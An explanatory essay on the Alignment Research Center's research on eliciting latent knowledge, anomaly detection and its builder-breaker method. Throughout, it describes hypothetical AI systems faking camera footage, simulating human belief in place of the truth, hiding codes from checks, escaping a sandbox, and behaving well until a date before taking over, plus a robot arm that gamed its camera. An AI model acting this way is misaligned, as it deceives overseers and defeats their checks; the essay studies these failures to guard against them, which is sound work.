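# What would make the Alignment Research Center conclude that its approach cannot work

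## What is ARC trying to detect, and what does its plan need to be true?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting machine learning systems to act as people intend. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 after four years at OpenAI, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. At OpenAI he led alignment research and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its output. ARC also set up ARC Evals to test what existing models could do. ARC Evals has since become a separate organisation, METR, while the theoretical work stayed at ARC.

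Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and remains an adviser there (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In the second half of 2026 he announced in a post, *Returning to ARC*, that he had come back as executive director. That September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

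He regards ARC's research as a backup. In the same post, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will stop working before systems become broadly superhuman, and ARC is preparing for that case. It wants a method that would work even in the worst case, so its researchers drop a proposal once a "breaker" can describe one plausible situation in which the "builder's" idea fails. In principle, such a situation could show that the whole programme cannot work.

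### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a security system. A diamond sits in a vault whose cameras, locks and other machinery are too complicated for a person to run by hand. The owner therefore trains a model, the predictor, which takes the camera footage and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the cameras will show afterwards. A second program, the planner, searches through many series of actions and picks one for which the forecast footage shows the diamond still there at the end.

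The owner cares about the diamond, but the planner only compares pictures. Some series of actions will end with the diamond gone and a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. A good predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, so the planner scores this plan as highly as one that keeps the thief out, without any part of the system malfunctioning. This is sensor tampering, where the measurements look good but the good outcome has not happened. A predictor that gets such a picture right has presumably represented the screen somewhere in its calculations, even though the footage doesn't show that a screen is there. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report what it represents about the world, including what the sensors do not show.

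Training the model on human answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" would not ensure that it answers truthfully. People would watch the footage and label each clip yes or no, and the model would be rewarded for matching the labels. It could do this by using whatever it represents about the diamond's position, or by predicting what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both methods produce the same answers and earn the same reward as long as nobody has touched the cameras. They differ only on clips where the screen is in place. If the screen fools the labellers, they label those clips "yes", so training penalises a truthful "no", and adding more of these labels makes the problem worse.

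This has happened on a small scale. Neyman (2023), a researcher at ARC, recalls in *Heuristic Arguments* an OpenAI experiment in which researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it had the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick. Neyman has some sympathy for the view that better oversight of this sort will be enough, but he thinks it is far from guaranteed, since a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit the loopholes in whatever oversight it faces. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, described an extreme case to Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in which every camera shows happy people and every heartbeat sensor reads normal, but everyone is dead. Inspecting the sensors more closely would not help in that case, so ARC looks inside the model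 instead.

### Explanations and heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find the reason, inside the model, why it predicts a diamond. A forecast of an undisturbed diamond is a very particular pattern of millions of pixels, in which several cameras agree with one another and an object stays the same from frame to frame. In its late 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC wants an account of how the calculation produces this pattern from the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and inputs. It sets aside the explanation that training fitted the model to reality, where diamonds stay put. For a simple predictor, the account might be that the model treats the diamond as a basic object whose properties stay the same over time. For a predictor that simulates physics, it would be a much longer explanation involving light reflecting off a stable arrangement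 of atoms.

ARC does not expect anyone to prove such a thing about a complex model. It hopes instead for a heuristic argument, which is a structured argument that estimates a quantity without proving the estimate, typically by treating things as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For example, we might want to estimate how often two consecutive whole numbers near a million are both prime. About one number in 14 there is prime. If we treat the two numbers as independent, both should be prime in about one pair in 14 × 14, or roughly 200. Then someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and the estimate falls to zero. The first argument was reasonable before anyone noticed this, but the second is better and replaces it.

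Heuristic arguments also treat evidence differently from ordinary experiments. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview of the agenda, illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks a thousand of them and finds 530 that do, ordinary sampling would put the share at 53%. A heuristic argument starts from 50% and a presumption that the numbers are unrelated, so the thousand results change the estimate only for the numbers checked, and the overall estimate rises to about 50.000003%. The rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This seems much more reasonable for a model that might behave well precisely because someone is testing it than for prime factors, where it may seem perverse.

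ARC uses "explanation" to mean a heuristic argument that accounts for a model's behaviour. The argument may be as large as the model itself, and a human need not be able to read it. This is more a description of what ARC is looking for than a definition. In the 2022 post, ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate notion of "explanation" yet, and according to the later overview, it has no clear definition of "mechanistic" either.

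### Checking for the usual reason

Suppose we had an explanation of why the diamond appears on camera: light reflects off an arrangement of atoms, and the arrangement does not change. Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the robber built the fake to match, but the explanation no longer covers it, since the atoms moved. If there is a screen in front of the lens instead, the explanation fails at an earlier step, because the camera no longer receives light from the diamond.

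The 2022 post also considers a robber who swaps the diamond for a replica that is perfect down to the last atom. Normally the arrangement of atoms persists because small disturbances are too weak to disrupt it. With the replica, it persists for a different reason: someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave everything as it was. The post suggests that if a robber did manage to act so that the diamond kept appearing for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond.

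Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) tries to detect when a computation produces a given behaviour through an unusual mechanism, or internal cause. The owner collects a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault, and finds an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. When the planner proposes a new plan with a good forecast, the owner tests whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast, and rejects the plan if it doesn't.

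The 2022 post also states this mathematically. Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on an input x, such as whether the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted set. Even on trusted cases, f varies around that average, for reasons the explanation should capture. For a new input x, the task is to work out how much of the gap f(x) − E[f] comes from the same reasons and how much comes from new ones.

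Neyman describes how the test might work on a model that earns a reward. The explanation identifies features of the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing its output. One feature might be the product of three activations. The test then predicts the reward on the new input from these features alone. If they are enough to explain the high reward the model received, its behaviour is normal. Otherwise, something else produced the reward, and the detector flags the input.

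Xu compares MAD with the anomaly detection a factory might use, which measures widgets and rejects any that lie several standard deviations from the average. Unlike the factory's test, MAD should accept a strange input if the model handles it in the familiar way. For example, a model that has learned to add can use the same method on numbers larger than any it met in training. MAD should also flag an input that looks ordinary but triggers a new process inside the model. Neyman thinks applying the factory's test directly to the activations would not work, because a naive version weights every direction in activation space equally, even though some affect what the model does far more than others.

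ARC hopes that the same check would catch a model that behaves well only while it has to. Filan asked Xu about a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. If training stops at day 40, the model will have behaved well throughout. Xu replied that an accurate explanation of this behavior must include the step "the check on the date always found that it was earlier than day 50", which is false on day 50. The check would therefore flag the model on day 50, even if nobody knew what it would do next.

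None of this is a working method yet. The Mike's-Eye overview lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's agenda, says that nobody has managed to state the hope behind it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". ARC now works mainly on estimating, from a model's structure, how often the model would do something catastrophic, and plans to then train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. This approach also depends on finding explanations. It does not entirely avoid the vault problem either, because somebody still has to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good.

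### Four conditions

For MAD to solve the vault problem in the worst case, four things have to be true.

1. Tampering always has a different mechanism from success. If a fake diamond could reach the screen by the very mechanism that puts a real one there, even a perfect detector would have nothing to flag. The 2022 post says only that this "may be fundamentally impossible" for the robber. Filan pressed Xu on the reverse problem too: a useful system will sometimes do new and harmless things, and a detector that flags all of them is little use. Xu granted that this was, in some sense, the heart of the issue.

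2. An efficient algorithm can tell the different mechanisms apart. Two mechanisms might differ and still leave no trace that anyone could find in a reasonable time. Language models offer everyday cases on which to try this out. A character in a story gets a factual question wrong, perhaps because the model does not know the answer, or perhaps because the model represents the character as ignorant or as a liar. The text can be the same in both cases, and the algorithm has to say which it was.

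3. Every important behaviour has an explanation. MAD has nothing to compare a new case with if the model's good behaviour on the trusted set is a brute fact. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* puts the requirement more strongly: for the approach to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour must be open to explanation, and counterexamples could be obstacles to it. Christiano calls this a philosophically bold bet and thinks it very likely to pay off.

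4. Someone can find the explanation at a cost comparable to that of training the model. An explanation that took a thousand times as long to find as the model took to train would be no help to a developer with competitors. ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture about how cheaply one can estimate a model's behaviour from its structure, belongs to its work on this condition. Here the people at ARC are least confident. The 2022 post allowed "a good chance" that finding explanations would prove impossible, by this plan or any other, and Christiano, on his return in 2026, put the odds that it is tractable at "less than 50-50".

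## How does one failure story defeat a proposal?

ARC's researchers look for the case that breaks a proposal by playing a game between the builder and the breaker, which Christiano and colleagues set out in their 2021 report. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the model on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a world in which the strategy might fail.
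3. The builder says what model they hope training would produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can try to show that the breaker's story is implausible. They might ask for more and more detail until they find a contradiction, or argue that training would produce the good model after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

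The builder can start with a broad idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that is difficult, the builder adds detail. The breaker describes only the parts of the world that affect the outcome. For ELK, these are how the predictor works out what is going on and how the people who label the training data answer questions. Both players can stay informal as long as they could be more precise if asked, as mathematicians leave out steps of a proof they know how to fill in.

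To win, the breaker has to argue that the trained model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows better. If a thief quickly steals the diamond and leaves a fake, "the diamond is still there" is clearly wrong. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, the right answer is debatable, so the breaker can't rely on that case.

A strategy must not fail in any story that is logically consistent and physically possible, and the breaker does not have to show that the story is likely. One reason for this strictness is that a method might work only while AI systems are unable to outsmart people, then break down quickly and with little warning once they can. Another is that researchers can analyse a simple imaginary case in their heads, and can work through many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. The drawback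 is that a strategy might work on every model anyone ever builds and still be rejected because of a story about a model that nobody builds. How far the breaker can stretch a story before it stops being plausible is a separate question.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

In ELK, the builder tries to train a reporter, an extra part attached to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. In the main test case, both the predictor and the human labellers reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts, or nodes, with arrows showing which facts depend on which and probabilities for each. The predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions as given, then works out the probabilities of everything else, including the footage to come. Any tampering that the forecast depends on must be represented somewhere in the predictor's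 nodes.

People use different nodes from the predictor. A person might have one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The builder wants a reporter that would search those points for the diamond and convert its position into one of the person's values. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

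The bad reporter is the human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from them.

Let z be the predictor's full internal state and v(z) the part a person could see, which is the footage and the actions. The direct translator gives the answer t(z), while the human simulator gives h(v(z)), where h is human reasoning. The simplest strategy is to train only on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened. In those cases t(z) and h(v(z)) are the same, so both reporters fit the training data perfectly. The breaker only has to point out that nothing in the training data requires training to find the direct translator, though the builder can reasonably hope it will, since the predictor has already modeled the scene.

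Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that no labels are mistaken. This assumption helps the builder, because mistaken labels would favour the human simulator, but the breaker still wins.

### Better labels

The first repair is to have someone who knows what really happened write the labels. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool observers. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it.

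The breaker responds with a better human simulator that reasons from human knowledge as thoroughly as it can. This simulator checks all hundred flaws, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. But it still fails if the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows, for example to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

So the builder tries to expand what humans know, with AI assistants that could run experiments, explain new ideas and help people keep up with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favor, that methods for training trustworthy assistants, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, work as intended. The breaker responds that gradient descent, the process that adjusts a model's weights during training, may find useful patterns with much less compute than anyone would need to explain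 them. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, might take far less compute to train than a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the compute needed for training, so the assistants may reach that limit before people have caught up. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed human possible within the limit.

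If gradient descent learns so efficiently, perhaps people could use it to improve their own understanding of the world. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the changes to the human Bayes net that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. People would then use the improved net to label the data. The breaker replies that the best net might not contain a node for "diamond", in which case people could use it to make excellent forecasts but couldn't ask it about anything except the footage.

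Christiano and colleagues do not think this is hopeless. They compare it to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Working out the universe's rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but people with the code might soon spot which parts of it correspond to everyday objects. The builder still has to explain how to recognise the right correspondence, which is the original problem.

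### Penalties on the reporter

The builder's other option is to look inside the reporter and penalise whatever distinguishes the human simulator from the direct translator. Training then minimises

error on the labels + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters have the same error, so the one with the lower penalty wins.

Penalising complexity may not favour the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary, which should make it simpler at first, but the dictionary may keep growing as the predictor does.

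Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program.

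**Computation time.** The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so the direct translator may only have to look up the answer, while the human simulator must reason its way to it. The breaker again makes the predictor enormous. With 10¹³ nodes, even looking up an answer could take longer than simulating a person. The builder can object that human reasoning does not take a fixed amount of time, because many problems are extremely hard to reason through, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message. But the direct translator may not be able to read an encrypted message either, and the simulator only needs to match the translator on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as weaker than the earlier ones. Someone might yet design questions that are slow to answer by simulating people and quick to answer by translation.

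The predictor works out the diamond's position before it forecasts the camera footage. The builder could penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to reach the nodes it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft happens, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether a viewer will see the rip.

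The breaker now imagines a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, viewers will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may not take it. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that a viewer will think so. This reporter is neither a pure translator nor a pure simulator. The breaker can design a new bad reporter for each penalty.

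The builder could penalise reporters that work with too many predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. For example, it might check whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in any other network. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way, so the penalty would apply to it. The breaker responds with a human simulator that first checks a few details of the predictor and outputs nonsense if they are not what it expects. It has to store a description of the predictor to do this, but that description is short if the predictor is a vast simulation that follows from a few physical laws.

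The last penalty applies when the reporter's answers are inconsistent across many inputs. Suppose the vault's system has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some plans share an innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, that helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor represents this connection and puts the chance of tampering under these plans at 49%. People notice the feature but not its significance, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe in 50% of the predictor's forecasts for these plans, when people would expect 2%.

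The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, and treats the two as independent. For each reassuring video, the human simulator considers the two explanations equally likely, as a person would. Overall, it reports each about 25% of the time, but both together less than 1% of the time. Independent reports would coincide about 6% of the time. This negative correlation comes from the way people interpret the footage, and a penalty could target it.

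A cheating reporter could find such correlations in its own answers and adjust the answers to hide them. It would have to identify where human expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. The breaker instead proposes using a model of intermediate size, perhaps twice as large as the human one, which is accurate enough to reveal the errors and takes little compute to run. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and think some check might still give honesty a large advantage.

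None of these counterexamples would end the game, because in each one an honest reporter exists and the breaker shows only that training might find a different one. A predictor in which tampering and safety left no distinguishable trace would be a much more serious problem, since it would defeat all of these proposals at once. Christiano and colleagues had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favoured the direct translator. By the end of the report, several of their penalties seemed able to handle the simplest version of the human simulator.

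Christiano and colleagues were most excited about the approach of asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's internal picture of the world is, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent. They could not say exactly what a "reason" was or how to use one in training, and ARC's later work on explanations takes up that question.

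### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to play the builder. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to propose a strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the story. A proposal that met this requirement earned at least $5,000, even if it did not solve ELK, and an idea that was new to ARC and especially promising or hard to break could earn $50,000.

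By this point the breaker had combined the separate stories into one difficult scenario. The predictor was enormous but had a short description, simulating a person was easy, and the reporter could sometimes predict what people would believe before it could determine what was true. Entrants had to handle all of these features at once or argue that some of them could not occur together.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had also added features in response to earlier outside suggestions, for which it paid four people a total of $11,000. Its *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* traces such suggestions to two hopes. The first is that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering, but the rules allow a world in which the AI has cut the cameras and controls off from reality and connected them to a convincing simulation, so that no later experiment reveals anything. The second is that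 hidden tampering would resemble the visible kind, but the rules also allow hidden tampering that has nothing in common with visible tampering that a person could recognise.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded a total of $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won $50,000.

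ARC was both breaker and judge for the ELK prize, and admitted that many of its decisions were fuzzy and its standards slightly inconsistent. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and it wrote in *ELK prize results* that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This convergence is weak evidence that few good ideas are left to find, because the entrants had all started from the same report.

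Many of the counterexamples again assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. If a builder could show that this assumption never holds, a large part of the breaker's case would fail. The main families of proposals fared as follows.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists sixteen individuals and teams under this heading. Truthful answers should carry more information about the predictor's state than a simulated person's guesses. But the reporter could hide a simple code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. If the builder restricts the wording and requires consistent answers, the reporter can still use a more elaborate code, hidden in details that the footage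 leaves open, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that only the elaborate code could defeat, and honourable mentions to those that the simple code could defeat.

A related set of proposals relied on recognising the human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. If the simulator contains a description of how people think, it should be easy to adapt for predicting what they will do. The breaker replied with a deliberately scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers but is useless for anything else. The scrambling adds some complexity, but the result can still be simpler than a direct translator.

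Sam Marks proposed making the reporter's answers change gradually. In a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. A human simulator would report a theft each time until the screen went up too fast to see, then suddenly report that the diamond was safe. A direct translator would barely change its answer. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed between one theft and the next. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer abruptly.

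Other entrants wanted to limit what the reporter could read, by penalising it for using too many of the predictor's activations or by compressing them first. But predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what is true. The best compression might even simulate a person and discard whatever that person wouldn't understand.

Another family of proposals relied on growing the reporter together with the predictor. For a very simple predictor, the direct translator might be the easiest reporter to learn. The builder could then enlarge the predictor in small steps and change the reporter only slightly each time, so that training never favored a switch to simulating people. The breaker supposed that at some point the predictor starts to use a completely different way of forecasting alongside the old one. The reporter then needs an entirely new translation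 for the new method, even if the predictor barely uses it at first, and adding a human simulator for that part is easier. The resulting reporter directly translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates people for the rest.

Some proposals tried to make honesty useful to the predictor. The predictor would describe the situation to a separate system that reasons as a person does, and use that system's conclusions in its own forecast. An accurate description should get the most useful help. In the breaker's failure story, the predictor instead describes an imaginary room with a computer in the corner, running a calculation whose result supposedly determines what happens next. The human-like system does the calculation the predictor needs but learns almost nothing about the real vault.

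## When is a counterexample beyond repair?

None of the counterexamples in the 2022 contest forced the builder to stop. A failure story describes how a method yields a badly misaligned or uncompetitive system. To end the programme, the breaker would need an irreducible counterexample, a failure story that survives every change to the method and every extra assumption ARC would accept. At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues did not think anyone had found one for ELK. They thought a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty would itself be major progress.

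ARC wants a single proposal that is safe and competitive in every plausible world. To defeat a particular proposal, the breaker needs only one plausible world in which it is unsafe or uncompetitive, and can choose a different world for the next proposal. An irreducible counterexample is a single world in which every possible proposal fails, and which ARC cannot reasonably assume away. ARC's goal would also be out of reach if every proposal failed in a different world, but this would be much harder to recognise, because the next proposal might still work.

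### Adding detail

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He tests it by making it more specific and looking for contradictions, or for strange implications he might want to rule out.

In one of Christiano's stories, which resembles the vault problem, an AI quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake the video by which people rate its plans. It might fool people by changing some configuration files, which opens a security hole nobody understands, and sending an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Perhaps its job was to design a computing cluster, and its score rises because the attacker corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. None of this contradicts anything Christiano knows about the world. He isn't certain that it would ever happen, but he concludes that human feedback alone cannot handle the worst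 case.

He can't fill in every detail, since a model might have billions of parameters. After questioning the story a limited number of times, he accepts that someone could fill in the rest.

The builder has most of the burden of proof in such a dispute. For example, the breaker might claim that gradient descent can outpace people and their AI assistants. The builder can ask whether people might learn a particular fact by doing a particular experiment, and Christiano and colleagues allow the breaker to answer "no" every time. To win, the builder must find a contradiction in the answers or give a general argument that people can learn whatever gradient descent can, and Christiano and colleagues do not see how to do either. The builder can still object that the breaker's simplified story leaves out something important about how people learn, and demand a version that includes it.

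If every known method looks doomed and he has no new ideas, Christiano looks again for flaws in the failure stories. He may also add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain lasting influence. The method still doesn't work in the discarded stories, so its safety depends on the assumption, which people then need to check.

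A counterexample that defeats a whole class of methods is more serious than one that defeats a single version. Christiano describes one for debate, amplification and other methods that rely on AI assistants. In his example, an AI watches a huge number of videos, and gradient descent tries many possible models of physics until it finds one that predicts them well. The model can also make commercially valuable predictions about events off camera, such as what code is running on a nearby computer. The search that found this model was far more complex than anything the AI can do while answering a question, so the search seems impossible to divide among the assistants.

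If developers don't trust the model, they can't use it and fall behind their competitors, but if they do trust it, they may choose a plan in which computers off camera hack the cameras. This happens whether the assistants debate one another or divide up the work, so the story is a counterexample to all these methods. It doesn't rule out every possible method, and Christiano went on to consider imitative generalization as a way around it.

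### The physics simulation that could not exist

Imitative generalization, the search for a model that people can adopt and predict with, favours models that people find plausible in advance and that predict the data well. If z is a model, its score is roughly

log (prior probability of z) + log (probability of the data, given z).

In Christiano's first failure story, the best model predicts what people will do by simulating the world atom by atom. It can easily read the training data out of the simulation, perhaps from the bits stored in the simulated computer that holds the data. The model therefore never has to identify which atoms make up a person or a camera.

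Suppose someone adds an account, w, of how the atoms relate to these familiar things. The prior probability of z and w together cannot be higher than that of z alone, and the predictions do not improve. The score therefore falls, and the search leaves out w, which people need in order to ask whether anyone has hacked the camera.

Christiano found that this story was inconsistent, so by his own rules he had to drop it. Because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, it would have to simulate itself in full detail along with everything else, which is impossible.

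But the breaker's counterexample works just as well in a more modest version, where the AI has to take shortcuts and think about some parts of the world in broad terms. Its concepts could still be finer-grained than ours, or alien to us, and an account of how they correspond to "person" and "camera" would again lower the prior without improving the predictions. The method therefore fails even if the AI doesn't simulate every atom. Christiano concluded that this version could probably happen and that he needed to improve or replace imitative generalization.

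The 2021 report describes the same difficulty using a network with no node for "diamond". The builder might avoid it by using gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as how transistors behave, while people kept their ordinary understanding of larger objects. Christiano and colleagues set this hope aside because they want a method for a world in which broad, incomprehensible models are extremely useful and developers have an economic incentive to take risks with them. They find it plausible that advanced AI will think in familiar terms, but don't believe anyone knows enough to be confident of it.

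Even the repaired story wasn't irreducible. Christiano thought it broke the most obvious versions of imitative generalization, but he could think of many ways to try to address it.

### Stories that ARC sets aside

Some failure stories are consistent but don't count against a proposal, at least at first. For example, a reporter could fit all its training data and still follow the rule "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'". Christiano and colleagues ignore such stories while they consider how to improve the training data, because they expect ordinary methods of discouraging needlessly odd solutions to prevent this failure.

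ARC leaves out mistaken labels because there are many plausible ways to reduce them, and because training an honest reporter looks hard enough without them. ARC thinks a method that could reliably train an honest reporter would probably tolerate a few labeling errors too.

Other stories involve facts that people had no opinion about. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and tiny robots in his brain make him say "7". Christiano and colleagues don't expect a method to report the robots, since Alice had no explanation for the 7 beyond chance. It would be different if she asked him for the capital of France and a machine had replaced the part of his brain that recalls such facts. If the machine made him say "Paris", it would be plainly false that he said it because he learned it at school.

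External agents are a more difficult exception. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers making sensors so robust that an AI couldn't tamper with them by accident, then looking for signs of deliberate tampering. The breaker can easily reply that there is always a simple way to tamper with the sensors, which is to build another agent and let it do the tampering. Because this plan is so simple, an AI might find it by accident however robust the sensors are.

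ARC does not abandon the approach at this point. The second agent still has to tamper deliberately, so a method that detects deliberate tampering in the first AI might extend to the second. ARC thinks it plausible that the approach works with external agents if and only if it works without them. Developers might also deal with the problem separately, by watching closely for actions that delegate tampering or by asking friendly AI systems to build their own agents to defend the sensors. ARC thinks it would be a mistake to write off an approach too early because of external agents, but researchers do have to confront them once they have solved the basic case.

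Christiano made a similar exception during the 2022 contest. In one family of counterexamples, the reporter breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, to cheat on a consistency check. He said ARC would definitely pay $50,000 for a proposal if this was the only kind of counterexample anyone could find. He thought defending against a confined reporter was generally easier than defending against an AI that controlled a whole vault. Running the reporter on encrypted data without ever decrypting it might be enough to defeat any attempt to break out, if this took only about ten times as much computing.

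He admitted that deciding which counterexamples to face first was a complicated aesthetic judgement. He wasn't sure anyone could define the problem narrowly enough to exclude the sandbox cases without also excluding difficulties that ARC wanted to solve.

ARC considers counterexamples even when they are bizarre. It accepts that a contrived pair of mechanisms that nobody could tell apart might interest only theorists. Such a pair would leave open how to measure the problem in real systems and how to design methods that fail gracefully. But an exotic counterexample is extremely valuable to people looking for a method that works in the worst case, because it can show that they need a further assumption.

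Many people object that no real neural network will learn to simulate physics from scratch or reason from a tidy list of axioms. Christiano agrees that real models will be messier, but expects powerful ones to include similar kinds of reasoning. He hasn't seen an alignment method that works because a model is complicated. A large, messy model is more likely to contain some neuron people can understand, but it's less likely that people can understand the whole model. But he rejects stories in which the model is too weak to speak a human language or roughly understand what people want.

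The messiness of a realistic model may still delay a failure. As a rough illustration, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works on a simple Bayes net with up to 10⁹ parameters. It might keep working on a realistic model with up to 10¹² parameters, because most of them would not belong to a single unified picture of the world.

### Does every method fail somewhere?

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought he could tell a failure story about any method. In his story, a developer trains a model but fails to consider a certain situation. The model learns a rule that works in every situation the developer considered but fails in the one they missed, which then arises in the real world. Shah couldn't see why this didn't meet Christiano's standard, since he thought there must be some way to fill in the details.

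Christiano replied that he starts from much the same story, but then tries to explain what about the rule and the situation leads the model to kill people. He would describe a model that does well in training and later turns dangerous, then try to refute the story by finding another model that does even better in training or is easier to learn. If he succeeds, training would not produce the dangerous model, and the story needs changing.

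This answers the objection that one all-purpose story defeats everything. It leaves open how much detail is enough, which Christiano agreed takes discretion. Shah said that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions and would struggle to use the method himself. The disagreement matters for an irreducible counterexample because one researcher might conclude that the programme has failed from a story that another considers unfinished.

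A broader version of the objection is that no algorithm can be safe under all conditions, so the standard is impossible to meet. Christiano's reply relies partly on an intuition about software. Insecure software is common, but if he wrote a program that began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would think he had made an avoidable design mistake. He doesn't have the same intuition about building a bridge that survives the worst case. One critic pointed out that people at least know how to sketch a bridge that won't fall down, but nobody can yet sketch an AI that avoids the failure Christiano describes.

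Christiano also thinks that worst-case alignment resembles a problem in theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. These are reasons to try, but they don't help much in deciding when to stop. He thinks the alignment problem is imprecisely stated, and that this is a big reason to be more sceptical about it than about other theoretical problems.

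### What counts as plausible?

Another reader asked Christiano which failures he counted as "plausible". Counting everything logically and physically possible would make his standard ordinary paranoia, but counting only likely events would mean he was no longer studying the worst case. Christiano saw plausibility as a spectrum and didn't think he needed a firm cutoff. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible over time, until it was obviously absurd.

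Counterexample stories work well enough for improving a method, because each one gives the builder something to fix and a few far-fetched ones do little harm. But when the decision is whether to give up, a single far-fetched story could end a programme that would have succeeded.

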